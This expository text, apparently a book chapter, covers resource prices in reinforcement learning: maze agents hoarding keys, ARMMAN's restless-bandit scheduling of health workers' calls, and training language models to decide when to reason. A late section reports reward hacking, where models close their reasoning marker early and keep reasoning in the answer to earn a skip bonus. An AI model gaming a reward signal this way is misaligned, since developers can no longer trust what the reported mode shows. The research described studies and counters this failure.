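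Varying the scarcity of keys during training gives the agent the experience it lacks, if the designer realises that scarcity matters and can create suitable situations. Training should include mazes with scarce keys and mazes with plentiful ones. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents only in mazes with plentiful keys, the agents did worse when keys were scarce. Varied training can't correct a faulty reward, however. If holding a key earns 5 points a step, a wider range of mazes may teach the agent to hoard keys in all of them.

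Some designers reward the means to a goal at first and remove the bonus later, as Huynh and co-workers did with bombs in Pommerman. The agent may still prefer the means afterwards. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to find an object of one colour and shape in a maze, then trained most of them to find a different one. Given pairs of objects in new mazes, the agents still tended to favour features of their first goal, even if the second stage had not rewarded those features.

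These mazes contained no costly resource, so the experiment does not show that a holding bonus would have the same effect. But it is a reason to test for hoarding after the bonus is removed, in situations where extra stock is useless. Good results on the training task would not rule out hoarding, since Langosco's agent also did well until keys became plentiful.

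## Allocating a limited number of health workers' calls

Health workers can't save unused calls for a later week, so the problem is choosing whom to call. ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit, sends automated voice messages about health to pregnant women and new mothers, but many stop listening. *Selective Intervention Planning using Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) reports that about 40% of enrolled women listened for 30 seconds or less to half the messages they answered. A call from a health worker can get a woman listening again, but the staff can phone only a few hundred of many thousands of women each week. A call achieves nothing if the woman would have kept listening anyway or won't listen whatever happens.

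When a single agent has a fixed budget for an episode, a counter can show it how much is left. Here the budget of calls renews every week, and calling one woman means forgoing the benefit another woman would have got from that call.

### The restless bandit

The standard model for this problem is the restless multi-armed bandit, which Peter Whittle introduced in 1988. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a nickname for a slot machine. A player faces many machines and can pull only a few arms at a time. The bandits are called restless because each machine's state keeps changing even when the player does not pull its arm.

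In ARMMAN's version, each woman is an arm and each call is a pull. A woman is engaged in a given week if she listens to at least one message for more than 30 seconds. For each woman, the model needs the probability that she will be engaged next week in four cases: engaged now or not, and with or without a call. The reward is 1 point per week for each engaged woman.

A call can affect whether a woman listens for many weeks. Suppose one woman misses messages at random. She has a 50% chance of listening next week without a call and is certain to listen with one, but after that her chance is 50% either way. Calling her gains an average of half an engaged week. Another woman has dropped out and won't return without a call. A call has a 30% chance of bringing her back, and once back she has a 90% chance of continuing each week. If nobody calls her again, the call gains an average of 0.3 × (1 +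 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 3 engaged weeks.

A rule that looks only one week ahead would call the wrong woman. Mate, Madaan and colleagues simulated mixtures of women like these and found that such a rule could do worse than calling at random (*Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, 2021).

### Replacing the budget with a price

Planning all the calls together is impossible in practice, because 7,668 women, each in one of two states, have 2^7,668 possible combinations of states. But only the weekly limit on calls links the women, so the planner can replace that limit with a penalty for each call and plan for each woman separately.

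Let a_i be 1 if woman i gets a call this week and 0 if she doesn't, and let K be the number of calls available. The programme wants the highest discounted total of Σ r(s_i), where r(s_i) is the reward for woman i's state, while keeping Σ a_i ≤ K every week. The Lagrangian method drops this limit and adds λ(K − Σ a_i) to each week's reward. Each unused call then earns λ, and each call over the limit loses λ. Rearranging gives

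Σ [r(s_i) − λa_i] + λK.

The last term is the same whoever gets a call. Everything else is a sum of separate terms, one per woman, in which a call simply costs λ. The planner can therefore work out each woman's action values on her own:

Q_i(s, a) = r(s) − λa + γE V_i(s′),

where V_i(s′) is the value of the better action in her next state. One enormous problem becomes thousands of problems with two states each.

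The planner still has to find the right λ. Adding λ to the problem never lowers the return of a schedule that respects the limit, because unused calls now add to the return. The best return with λ is therefore an upper bound on what the programme can achieve within the limit, and the planner chooses the λ that makes this bound as low as possible.

Suppose there are three women and one call, and only next week matters.

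| | Chance of listening without a call | Chance with a call | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman A | 20% | 70% | 0.5 |
| Woman B | 5% | 35% | 0.3 |
| Woman C | 85% | 95% | 0.1 |

A call does more for woman A, even though woman B is the least likely to listen. At each price, a woman is worth calling if her gain exceeds it. The bound is the price of the one available call plus the total amount by which these women's gains exceed the price.

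| Price | Worth calling | Upper bound on the total gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A, B and C | 0.9 |
| 0.2 | A and B | 0.6 |
| 0.4 | A | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | Nobody | 0.6 |

At any price between 0.3 and 0.5, only woman A gets a call. The bound is also lowest in this range, where it equals 0.5, the actual gain from calling her.

Each woman's Whittle index is the extra reward for not calling her at which calling and not calling are equally good. Adding λ to the reward for every call not made has the same effect on the decision as subtracting λ for every call made. In this example the indices are the gains, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. Over a longer period they also include the later effects of a call.

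A single penalty per call keeps the number of calls within the limit only on average, so some weeks would have too many. ARMMAN's system instead ranks the women by their indices each week and selects the top K. Under certain conditions, this comes close to the best possible schedule when there are many people and many calls, though it doesn't always match it. One condition is that raising the penalty never makes someone worth calling who wasn't before.

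### Learning the prices by trial and error

These calculations require each person's probabilities, which are unknown in a new programme. *Q-Learning Lagrange Policies for Multi-Action Restless Bandits* (Killian, Shah and colleagues, 2021) presents two algorithms that learn prices from experience and allow for several kinds of help with different costs, such as a text message, a call or a visit.

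The MAIQL algorithm learns the indices directly, treating each one as a penalty on an action. It raises the penalty if the action currently looks better than the next less resource-intensive one, and lowers it if the action looks worse. The penalty settles where the two actions are equally good. Learning is slow because the penalties have to adjust much more slowly than the action values.

The other algorithm, LPQL, estimates each person's action values at thousands of possible penalties for using the resource at once. A single observation can update all these estimates because each penalty is a known amount subtracted from the reward. LPQL then picks the penalty with the lowest upper bound and spends the budget on the actions with the highest total value at that penalty.

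Killian and colleagues compared these with an algorithm that ignored the price of future actions. In one simulation, a quarter of the patients needed help every round to stay in a good state and were hard to bring back once they left it. The rest stayed well for many rounds after one action and recovered easily. The comparison algorithm spent its budget on the first group because, if future help is free, neglecting a patient in the second group today does little harm, since someone can help tomorrow. With 16 patients and a budget of 4 or 8 units a round, helping the second group was much better, and both new algorithms learned to do so. They matched a planner that knew all the probabilities.

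LPQL was also more adaptable. When the researchers drew costs, rewards and probabilities at random, it came close to the best available plan after about 10,000 rounds, while MAIQL settled on a worse policy. MAIQL assumes evenly spaced costs and diminishing benefits from costlier actions, conditions that randomly drawn values rarely meet. LPQL again learned fastest in a test that used adherence records from tuberculosis patients, although the researchers had to invent the effects of the interventions.

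At one decision a week, 10,000 rounds would take 192 years. Killian and colleagues acknowledge that their methods need too many samples for programmes with short horizons. ARMMAN needed a way to estimate the prices before making the calls.

### The trial with 23,003 women

Mate and colleagues used the records of 4,238 women who had enrolled earlier. Few had received enough calls to show how they responded individually, so the researchers pooled the records of similar women. They formed 40 groups based on how women's listening changed without calls, then trained a model to place new women in these groups using details such as age, education and income. Each group had two states, which gave 80 possible indices that the system could look up every week.

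In April 2021, the researchers randomly divided 23,003 women into three groups of almost equal size. One group received no extra calls. In another, staff called women in the order they had enrolled, as non-profits often do. In the third, staff called the women with the highest Whittle indices. Each of these last two groups received an average of 225 extra calls a week for seven weeks, enough to reach about a fifth of its women. The staff did not know which group a woman was in.

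The researchers measured how far the number of engaged women fell below its starting level each week, then added up these weekly shortfalls. One engagement drop means one fewer engaged woman for one week.

| | No extra calls | Enrolment order | Whittle index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement drops | 1,944 | 1,843 | 1,322 |
| Reduction | – | 5.2% | 32.0% |

Choosing whom to call by Whittle index saved about one engaged week for every 2.5 calls, compared with one for every 16 when workers called in enrolment order. The improvement from index-based calls over no extra calls was barely statistically significant (p = 0.044), and the evidence that the index beat enrolment order was weaker (p = 0.098). Calling in enrolment order had no detectable effect compared with making no extra calls (p = 0.740).

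In the first week, the index-based system sent every call to a disengaged woman, while 36% of the calls made in enrolment order went to women who were already engaged. The system also concentrated its calls on the few groups most likely to respond. By the seventh week, 31.2% of the disengaged women it had selected were listening again, compared with 13.7% of those selected by enrolment order. Some of these women might have returned without a call, so the totals for the whole groups are better evidence that the calls worked.

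### Better predictions, worse calls

Two further studies, of 44,000 women in January 2022 and 15,000 in May 2022, did not repeat this success. *Decision-Focused Evaluation* (Verma, Verma and colleagues, 2023) reports that the system did not prevent a significant number of engagement drops in either study.

The average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 0.382 in 2021 to 0.345 in May 2022 while the results got worse, so inaccurate predictions don't explain the pattern. But most of these predictions never affect a decision. If a woman is far down the ranking, even a large error may leave her there, while a small error near the cut-off changes who gets a call.

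The researchers therefore looked at the 200 women ranked highest each week and measured how far each was from her correct place, as a fraction of the whole list. The average error was 0.436 in 2021, 0.495 in January 2022 and 0.486 in May 2022, which matches the order of the studies' results. Choosing at random would give an error of just under 0.5, so by this measure the ranking in the two later studies was hardly better than chance. But the "correct" places are estimates, because more than 80% of the women never received a call.

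Decision-focused learning tries to solve this problem by training the prediction model to increase the engagement that the resulting calls should produce, as estimated from past data, rather than to predict probabilities accurately. *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with three groups of 3,000 women. Two groups received 300 calls a week for six weeks. The decision-focused system reduced engagement drops by 31% compared with no extra calls, while the older method reduced them by 10%. This is one trial, and the earlier results varied a lot between groups of women.

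ARMMAN began using its system, SAHELI, for routine work in April 2022. The system sent health workers a weekly list of women to call, and had served more than 350,000 mothers by the time the project ended in summer 2025.

### Does more listening improve health?

The reward measures engagement with messages, not health. A woman who listens to 31 seconds of one message counts as much as one who hears every message in full. The reward also gives the same weight to a healthy woman and one with a dangerous pregnancy, so the system prioritizes women whose listening is easy to change, who may not be the women who would benefit most medically.

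Earlier studies, including a partly randomized trial published in 2020, found that the messages improved mothers' knowledge and their care of themselves and their babies. This is evidence that listening to the messages helps in general, but it doesn't show that the extra listening that results from health workers' calls has the same benefit. *Preliminary Study of the Impact of AI-Based Interventions* (Dasgupta, Hedge and colleagues, 2024) describes a preliminary survey that found positive trends but was inconclusive.

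Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Listenership*, ran a larger trial with 34,453 women, who enrolled in three monthly cohorts. Health workers called women selected from one half, while the researchers selected women from the other half in the same way but did not have them called. Listening rose by 3.6% among the women called and fell by 8.5% among those selected but not called. Interviewers who did not know which group each mother was in later surveyed mothers about their health and their babies. The main results come from the first two cohorts.

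| | No call | Call | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still taking calcium after the birth | 24.4% | 30.6% | 0.041 |
| Still taking iron after the birth | 23.4% | 28.3% | 0.098 |
| Birth weight answer scored as correct | 76.6% | 83.6% | 0.008 |

The calcium result is the most direct evidence that the calls changed behaviour. The birth weight result is harder to interpret because the survey counted an answer as correct if the baby weighed 2.5 kilograms or more, and 99% of mothers in both groups said they knew the weight. The difference may therefore reflect heavier babies, or chance, rather than better knowledge.

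These are also the best three of 22 results. With that many comparisons, about one should fall below p = 0.05 by chance, and none of these would pass a standard correction for multiple tests. The third cohort showed no significant difference. Dasgupta and colleagues suggest that its members already listened often enough to hear the important messages, which ARMMAN repeats. If so, an extra week of listening is worth less to a woman who listens regularly, but the reward counts every engaged week equally.

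Another weakness of the comparison is that the surveyed women in the group with calls had all answered the health worker's call, while the other group included women who might not have answered. Matching women with similar Whittle indices reduces this difference but may not remove it, since people who pick up the phone may also be more likely to take their supplements. The trial gives only tentative support to Verma and colleagues' conclusion that higher engagement leads directly to healthier behaviour, and it did not measure whether the mothers or babies were healthier as a result.

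### Prices set by hand

Designers often choose the price of a resource themselves. In *Prescriptive Process Monitoring Under Resource Constraints*, Shoush and Dumas (2023) trained an agent to decide when a bank should send a loan applicant a second offer. They valued a successful application at $60, an offer at −$30 and the proper use of staff at $10. These values give the following rewards.

| Situation | Send an offer | Hold back |
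|---|---|---|
| Staff free, offer helps | 60 × effect − 20 | −70 |
| Staff free, offer does harm | −100 | 70 |
| Staff free, applicant would accept anyway | −40 | 70 |
| No staff free | −10 | 10 |

The agent earns a reward, rather than zero, for correctly holding back. Shoush and Dumas found that the agent did better with the $10 term than without it. But under the formula, the agent also earns more by sending some offers that aren't worth making. For example, an offer that raises the chance of success by 20 percentage points gains $12 and costs $30, yet the agent earns −8 for sending it and −70 for holding back. As the formula is written, sending always earns more when the effect is positive, although an offer gains more than it costs only when the effect exceeds 50 percentage points.

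The agent observes how many staff are free and how quickly new applications are arriving, which it needs to judge how valuable an employee's time is. However, each episode covers only one application, so the return leaves out what later applicants lose when all the staff are busy. The reward therefore gives the agent little incentive to keep anyone free for them.

How well the same reward worked varied widely with staffing. On one set of loan records, with three employees available, the agent began making steady gains after 222 applications and gained a total of $103,200. With four employees, it needed 6,572 applications and gained $14,300. Much of the difference in dollars arises because the researchers counted gains only once they had become steady.

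Wolf (2022), in *Climate Change Policy Exploration using Reinforcement Learning*, used an even simpler penalty for acting. In a small model of the climate and economy, the agent could slow economic growth, make renewable energy cheaper, do both or do neither each year. Taking either action alone halved that year's reward, and taking both cut it to a quarter. Wolf calls these numbers "arbitrarily chosen".

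The table shows how often four algorithms reached a sustainable future during training.

| Algorithm | No action cost | With action cost |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 59.2% | 49.3% |
| An improved DQN | 64.5% | 57.4% |
| PPO | 59.7% | 0% |
| A2C | 12.1% | 0% |

Both versions of DQN learned to intervene early and then let renewable energy grow without further help. PPO and A2C learned never to intervene, even though the DQN agents' results show that intervention was worth its cost. Wolf attributes this failure to too little exploration, which makes it another non-use trap. The arbitrary cost also makes the successful policies hard to interpret, because the agents may have stopped intervening to avoid the cost rather than because intervention was no longer needed.

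### When demand changes

A fixed price can work if a programme can buy as many calls as it wants at the same cost. A call is then worth making whenever its benefit exceeds that cost, however many other people need one. The designer still has to express money and benefits in the same units.

With a fixed number of staff, the right penalty per call depends on who else needs a call. When there is one call for the three women in the earlier example, a penalty of 0.4 correctly selects woman A. If a second health worker makes another call available, the same penalty leaves it unused, although calling woman B would gain 0.3. The penalty should then fall to between 0.1 and 0.3.

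Suppose two more women enrol, with gains of 0.6 and 0.7, and there is still only one call. At a price of 0.4, three women are now worth calling, and staff who work through the list in order of enrolment would call woman A and miss the larger gains. The price should now be between 0.6 and 0.7, so that only the woman with the largest gain is worth calling.

Ranking people by their Whittle indices handles both changes without anyone resetting a price. The programme goes further down the list when it has more calls, and it ranks newcomers by their own indices. But the indices depend on estimates of how people respond, and the 2022 studies show that a ranking can become nearly useless when those estimates are wrong for the people at the top.

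## Language models deciding when to reason at length

A language model can reason at length about every question, unlike a programme with a fixed number of calls, which can't use one on every case. But long reasoning takes time and money and often leaves the answer unchanged.

Before it answers, a reasoning model writes intermediate text in which it works through the problem, tries alternatives and checks its results. This text is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI tells developers that its models may write from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, and it charges for them as it does for the answer.

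Special markers usually show where a model's reasoning begins and ends. If the closing marker comes immediately, the model answers directly. Researchers call this no-thinking mode, as opposed to thinking mode, in which the model reasons first. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared the two modes in *AdaptThink*, using a 7-billion-parameter model on three sets of maths problems.

| Test | Accuracy without thinking | Accuracy with thinking | Tokens without thinking | Tokens with thinking |
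|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 85.1% | 87.9% | 283 | 682 |
| MATH500 (high-school competitions) | 80.6% | 90.2% | 697 | 3,674 |
| AIME 2024 (olympiad level) | 24.2% | 53.5% | 1,929 | 10,306 |

Thinking raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points on the easiest test and 29 on the hardest. On the three easiest of MATH500's five difficulty levels, accuracy was about the same with and without thinking.

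A question can also be too hard for thinking to help. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) sorted questions by how often a model answered them correctly. Reasoning length mattered on questions the model got right 25% to 75% of the time and made little difference on easier or harder ones. In the middle group, accuracy was highest when the reasoning was close to its usual length.

In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), the model Kimi K3 nearly always solved four of five programming tasks regardless of effort, with one large exception. When given only the original report of one bug, it succeeded 47% of the time at low effort and 99% at high effort. Clearer descriptions of the same bug raised its success rate to 99.6%, so better instructions helped as much as more reasoning.

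### A reward that pays for wrong answers

Developers often train reasoning models with GRPO, which compares several answers to the same question, as it compared attempts by the text-based gridworld agents. A program checks each answer, and Raschka's *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* describes the usual reward as 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. This reward is the same however long the reasoning is, so it doesn't train the model to keep its reasoning short.

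Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Think*, started with a reward that favours answering directly.

| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| With thinking | 1 | 0 |
| Without thinking | 2 | −1 |

Let p be the model's accuracy on a question with thinking and q its accuracy without. Thinking earns p on average. Skipping it earns

2q − (1 − q) = 3q − 1,

which is more than p whenever q exceeds (1 + p)/3.

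| Accuracy with thinking | Skipping earns more if accuracy without thinking is above |
|---|---|
| 100% | 67% |
| 90% | 63% |
| 70% | 57% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 20% | 40% |

If the model is right 90% of the time with thinking and 65% without, its average reward is 0.90 when it thinks and 0.95 when it skips thinking. The reward therefore trains the model to skip thinking and lose 25 percentage points of accuracy, which few users would accept.

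When accuracy with thinking is below 50%, the error goes the other way, and skipping has to be more accurate than thinking to earn a higher reward. On a question that the model always gets wrong, thinking earns 0 and skipping earns −1, so the reward favours long reasoning even though it doesn't help.

### Collapse to one mode

When Tu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on this reward, it soon began thinking about every question. When they added a length penalty, it stopped thinking altogether.

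The model's accuracy before training helps explain the first result. On a test of competition problems, it scored 83.1% with thinking and 70.4% without, so its average reward would have been 0.83 with thinking and 1.11 without. On AIME, it scored 27.5% with thinking and 15.8% without, for average rewards of 0.28 and −0.53. The best policy under this reward would therefore use both modes.

Across all five of the paper's tests, however, thinking would have earned an average reward of 0.49, and skipping it 0.13. A model that can't yet tell which questions need thinking will learn to think about all of them, much as the warehouse robot learned to stop spraying even during fires. An ellipsis in the prompt made this model skip thinking some of the time, but it couldn't tell when thinking was needed and skipped it about as often on hard questions as on easy ones.

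A different paper with the same main title, *Learning When to Think* (2026), explains why the collapse continues once it has begun. If one mode has even a small advantage, the model uses it more often, so training reinforces it more often. A mixture of modes is therefore unstable, and the model moves toward always using one, which is stable. A model that has stopped thinking is also in the non-use trap, because it has no examples of thinking to compare with its direct answers.

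Tu and colleagues prevented the collapse by adjusting the reward according to how often the model used each mode in a batch of answers. If z is the share of answers with thinking, the adjustment is

d = 2(z − 0.5)

when z is above one half, and zero otherwise. A correct answer with thinking then earns 1 − d and a wrong one earns −d. A similar rule lowers the rewards for skipping when skipping is too common.

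| Answers with thinking | Correct, with thinking | Wrong, with thinking | Correct, without | Wrong, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | −1.6 |
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| 80% | 0.4 | −0.6 | 2 | −1 |

The adjustment penalizes thinking more heavily the more often the model thinks. When the model thinks in 80% of its answers, the reward for each of those answers is 0.6 lower than usual. But the target of thinking in half of all answers is arbitrary, since it doesn't depend on how many questions need thinking.

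The researchers used balancing only in the first stage of training, to keep both modes in use while the model learned to tell questions apart. They then returned to the original reward, and the mix of modes stayed stable. In the last stage they rewarded shorter correct answers and longer wrong ones.

| Stage | Average accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.6% | 10,633 |
| After balancing | 45.6% | 6,465 |
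| After training without balancing | 51.4% | 7,295 |
| After rewards for length | 51.7% | 5,108 |

The final model was slightly more accurate than the original and wrote half as much. When the researchers left out the middle stage, accuracy reached only 47.6%. The gain over the original model probably comes largely from extra training on maths. FastCuRL, which was trained from the same starting point without learning to skip reasoning, scored 56.7% with 6,571 tokens.

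### Accepting only a small loss of accuracy

AdaptThink's objective is to skip thinking as often as possible without making the model less accurate than it was before training. As in the planning of health workers' calls, the researchers replaced the constraint with a price. Each answer earns

correctness + δ (if it skips thinking) − the original model's accuracy on that question,

where correctness is 1 or 0 and δ is 0.05. The last term is the same in both modes. Skipping therefore earns more than thinking only when it lowers accuracy by less than 5 percentage points. If the model is right 90% of the time with thinking, it should skip only when it would be right more than 85% of the time without, instead of 63% under the naive reward.

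The original model almost never skipped thinking, so it would have had no direct answers to learn from. The researchers forced half of the training answers to begin with the marker that closes the reasoning, and the other half with a word that typically opens reasoning, such as "Alright". The training formula corrects for how often the model would have chosen each mode on its own. With ordinary GRPO, the average answer on MATH500 shrank only to about 3,500 tokens before growing again. With balanced sampling, it fell below 2,000.

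| Model and test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after | Answers without thinking, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, GSM8K | 79.0% | 83.1% | 978 | 480 | 86.9% |
| 1.5 billion, MATH500 | 80.6% | 82.0% | 4,887 | 1,782 | 76.8% |
| 1.5 billion, AIME 2024 | 29.4% | 31.0% | 12,073 | 6,679 | 40.4% |
| 7 billion, GSM8K | 87.9% | 91.0% | 682 | 309 | 99.6% |
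| 7 billion, MATH500 | 90.2% | 92.0% | 3,674 | 1,875 | 76.6% |
| 7 billion, AIME 2024 | 53.5% | 55.6% | 10,306 | 8,599 | 6.3% |

Both models learned to skip mostly on the easier tests. They also skipped about 16% of the time on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, although they had trained only on maths. Their MMLU answers became more than 30% shorter without losing accuracy.

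The choice of δ still matters. The researchers tried several values on the smaller model and compared the results with the original.

| δ | Change in average accuracy (points) | Change in average length |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +5.5 | −32.8% |
| 0.05 | +2.4 | −53.0% |
| 0.1 | −0.5 | −64.5% |

Even with no bonus for skipping long reasoning, the model skipped it on at least half of the questions in the two easier tests. Accuracy was about 3 points lower with a bonus of 0.05 than with no bonus. The published gain of 2.4 points is therefore a larger gain from training minus a loss from skipping. With a bonus of 0.1, accuracy fell below the original model's because the researchers set δ by hand instead of adjusting it until the constraint held.

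### Thinking after the closing marker

A reward for skipping reasoning is meant to save tokens, but it depends on a marker in the text. A model can earn the reward by closing its reasoning section immediately and then reasoning in the answer. *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (2026) describes this as reward hacking.

Results from Tu and colleagues suggest that a model can do much of its reasoning outside the thinking section. When they forced their trained model to skip that section, it wrote an average of 4,722 tokens and got 50.9% of questions right. Before training, a similar instruction had led to 2,528 tokens and 37.5% accuracy. The trained model did only slightly better when it could choose its own mode (51.7%, with 5,108 tokens), so by then the marker for skipping the thinking section made little difference.

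*The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) reached a similar conclusion by intervening on models' weights and internal activity. When researchers train a model only in no-thinking mode, much of its improvement comes from thinking that leaks into that mode. Better scores in no-thinking mode therefore don't prove that the model has learned to solve problems more directly.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues checked AdaptThink by measuring the share of direct answers that contained words typical of reasoning, such as "Wait". For the 7-billion-parameter model, this share rose from 0.9% to 4.2%. They suggest giving such answers no reward, but a model could avoid those words and still reason.

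A limit on the length of direct answers is harder to evade, but a single limit doesn't suit every question because a direct answer to a complicated problem may need many steps. *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* sets a separate limit for each question, based on the length of the solution the model writes after thinking.

Reasoning after the marker isn't always a fault. *When to Continue Thinking* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) found that models told to stop thinking resumed on 42.6% of AIME problems but only 9.4% of MATH500 problems. To use this tendency, the researchers began every training answer with a statement that thinking was finished and let the model resume if it needed to. After training, the smaller of their two models resumed on 80.6% of AIME problems and 2.6% of GSM8K problems. They penalized excess length instead of rewarding the marker, so the model gained nothing by disguising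 its reasoning.

### Training the token that picks the mode

Two papers from 2026 focus on the token that selects the mode. This token acts as a gate, like LICRA's decision about whether to brake, but the same network produces both the token and everything after it.

In *AdaThinking-E*, Wang, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions about document images. They first taught the models to answer both with and without thinking. When they then applied ordinary GRPO, the models stopped thinking, even on hard questions. The researchers attribute this to GRPO dividing an answer's reward among its tokens, which gives each token of a short answer a larger share.

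They therefore trained the mode token separately from the rest of the answer, which earned rewards only for correctness and format. The mode token's reward depended on its entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 if the model is equally likely to choose either mode, 0.47 if it chooses one mode 90% of the time, and 0 if it always chooses the same one. High entropy earned more early in training, so the model tried both modes, and low entropy earned more later, so it settled on one mode for each question.

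Entropy alone doesn't show which mode is better, so the researchers multiply the reward by a weight that is larger for the mode with more correct answers. They also add rules that favour thinking when both modes do badly and skipping it when both do about equally well. These rules weaken their claim that the model learns when to think without human judgement. On OCR-Reasoning, a hard test of reasoning about text in images, the model used the thinking mode for 83% of questions without the rules and 62% with them, and it was slightly less accurate without them.

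The table compares modes of the same trained model and two versions trained with a constant entropy reward. ChartQA is the easier test.

| | ChartQA accuracy | ChartQA thinking | OCR-Reasoning accuracy | OCR-Reasoning thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced never to think | 88.4% | 0% | 21.7% | 0% |
| Forced always to think | 88.5% | 100% | 26.1% | 100% |
| Chooses for itself | 89.1% | 24% | 26.5% | 62% |
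| High entropy rewarded throughout | 88.1% | 76% | 23.7% | 48% |
| Low entropy rewarded throughout | 87.8% | 0% | 18.7% | 0% |

When the model chose whether to think, it was about as accurate as when it always thought, and it thought much less often. Rewarding certainty from the start brought back the collapse. Rewarding uncertainty throughout led the model to think more about easier questions than harder ones.

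*Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) examines how GRPO treats long correct answers. Suppose a short correct answer earns 1, a long correct answer 0.5, and a wrong answer 0. If the model gives two short correct answers, one long correct answer and one short wrong answer, the average reward is 0.625. The long correct answer scores below that average, so training makes it less likely.

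Their fix compares answers by correctness alone, then adds a small bonus to the short correct ones. In the example, all three correct answers now earn 1 and the average is 0.75, so the long answer scores above average. The bonus still favours short answers, but training no longer makes a correct answer less likely because it is long. AdaptThink instead adds its bonus to every direct answer, including wrong ones.

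The researchers also changed how much each token counts in training. GRPO divides an answer's effect on training by its length, so a token in a 100-token answer has 100 times the weight of one in a 10,000-token answer. They reduced this ratio to about 6 and multiplied the weight of the mode token by 10. Without the extra weight on the mode token, the share of answers that used thinking hardly changed during training.

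They trained AdaptThink and another method, Thinkless, from the same starting models as their own method, so the comparison is fairer than one between published scores. The table shows average changes on MATH500 and two AIME tests, relative to a model that always thinks.

| Method | Accuracy, 1.5 billion (points) | Length, 1.5 billion | Accuracy, 7 billion (points) | Length, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
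| AdaptThink | +0.9 | −38.3% | 0.0 | −39.9% |
| Thinkless | −1.5 | −32.6% | −0.5 | −41.6% |
| Xu and colleagues | +3.7 | −40.6% | +3.6 | −43.9% |

All three methods saved about the same number of tokens, so they differ mainly in accuracy. Xu and colleagues' method beat AdaThink by about 3 points. The AIME tests are small, though. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the larger model's 4-point lead there amounts to about one problem. AdaThinking-E can't be ranked against these methods because its tests involve documents, not maths.

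### Penalties on length

A length penalty reduces the reward with every token, while a bonus for skipping thinking amounts to a fixed penalty for thinking at all. The two can lead to opposite decisions. Before training, thinking had the following effects on the 7-billion-parameter model's results.

| Test | Gain in accuracy (points) | Extra tokens | Net gain at a fixed charge of 5 points | Net gain at 5 points per 1,000 tokens |
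|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 2.8 | 399 | −2.2 | +0.8 |
| MATH500 | 9.6 | 2,977 | +4.6 | −5.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 29.3 | 8,377 | +24.3 | −12.6 |

If the model had to choose one mode for each test, the fixed charge would lead it to think only on the two harder tests, while the per-token charge would lead it to think only on the easiest, because hard problems need so many more tokens. A per-token charge is accurate if all tokens matter equally to the designer and all correct answers do too. But it doesn't suit a designer who wants to cut only wasted reasoning, because it also cuts useful reasoning on the hardest questions.

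GRPO's comparisons can make this worse. In one experiment, *To Think or Not to Think* used the reward

correctness − length/maximum length.

When a length penalty applies to every answer and all the sampled answers to a hard question are wrong, their rewards differ only because of length, so training favours the shortest. The model learns to give up sooner on the questions where it most needs to explore. Penalising length only in correct answers avoids this problem, but *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) reports that simply combining such a penalty with a reward for correctness often lowers performance, partly because the penalty doesn't match the difficulty of the question.

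Several newer penalties depend on how often the model gets a question right, which builds context into the reward. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues penalize length beyond that of the shortest correct answer, but only once accuracy within a group of answers reaches a threshold. In their main experiment, every answer in the group had to be correct.

Average accuracy on five tests was 67.5%, compared with 68.7% for the same 1.5-billion-parameter model trained by ordinary GRPO, and average length was 3,434 tokens instead of 5,087. On GSM8K, answers became 78% shorter and accuracy fell by 1.8 points, while on AIME they became 21% shorter with no loss of accuracy, a pattern that a flat per-token penalty fails to produce.

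*Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) reduces the penalty gradually instead of switching it off. It multiplies the penalty on correct answers by the share of attempts that succeed, raised to a power. With a power of 1, a correct answer to a problem solved once in eight attempts gets an eighth of the full penalty. *Compress the Easy, Explore the Hard* (2026) penalizes long reasoning on a question only when the model is doing better on that question than it did before.

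A high success rate doesn't show that a model's reasoning was unnecessary. The model may solve a problem every time with 5,000 tokens of reasoning and never without them. Penalties based on success rate treat such a problem as easy, and they ease only after the model has shortened its reasoning too far and started to fail. AdaptThink avoids this error by trying each question with and without reasoning.

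Researchers disagree about whether models should reason for longer on the hardest questions. *Balancing the Reasoning Load* (2026) found that models' answers get longer as problems get harder, but shorter on the hardest ones. It attributes this to overconfidence, and its method rewards longer answers to difficult problems. *To Think or Not to Think* found that length makes little difference when a model rarely succeeds, which suggests much of the extra reasoning would be wasted. Both could be right, since longer attempts may help a model find new solutions during training even if they seldom help it afterwards.

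### Letting the user set the effort

A model can learn to estimate how hard a question is, but it can't determine how much a better answer is worth to the user. Developers now let users indicate this with an effort setting. The model then decides how much to reason within that setting.

Anthropic's *Steering thinking* explains that Claude decides for each request whether to think and how much. At low effort, it skips thinking on simple tasks. At high effort, the default, it almost always thinks, and at maximum effort it always does. For Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic recommends effort settings instead of an earlier control that set a fixed budget of thinking tokens.

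OpenAI's reasoning settings run from "none" to "max", though not every model supports all of them. At any given setting, its models use fewer tokens on simpler tasks. Users can't turn reasoning off completely in GPT-6.2 Astra, which doesn't support "none". Thinking Machines' *Thinking effort* describes a continuous scale for its model Inkling, from 0 up to but not including 1, and warns that a higher number doesn't guarantee a more accurate answer.

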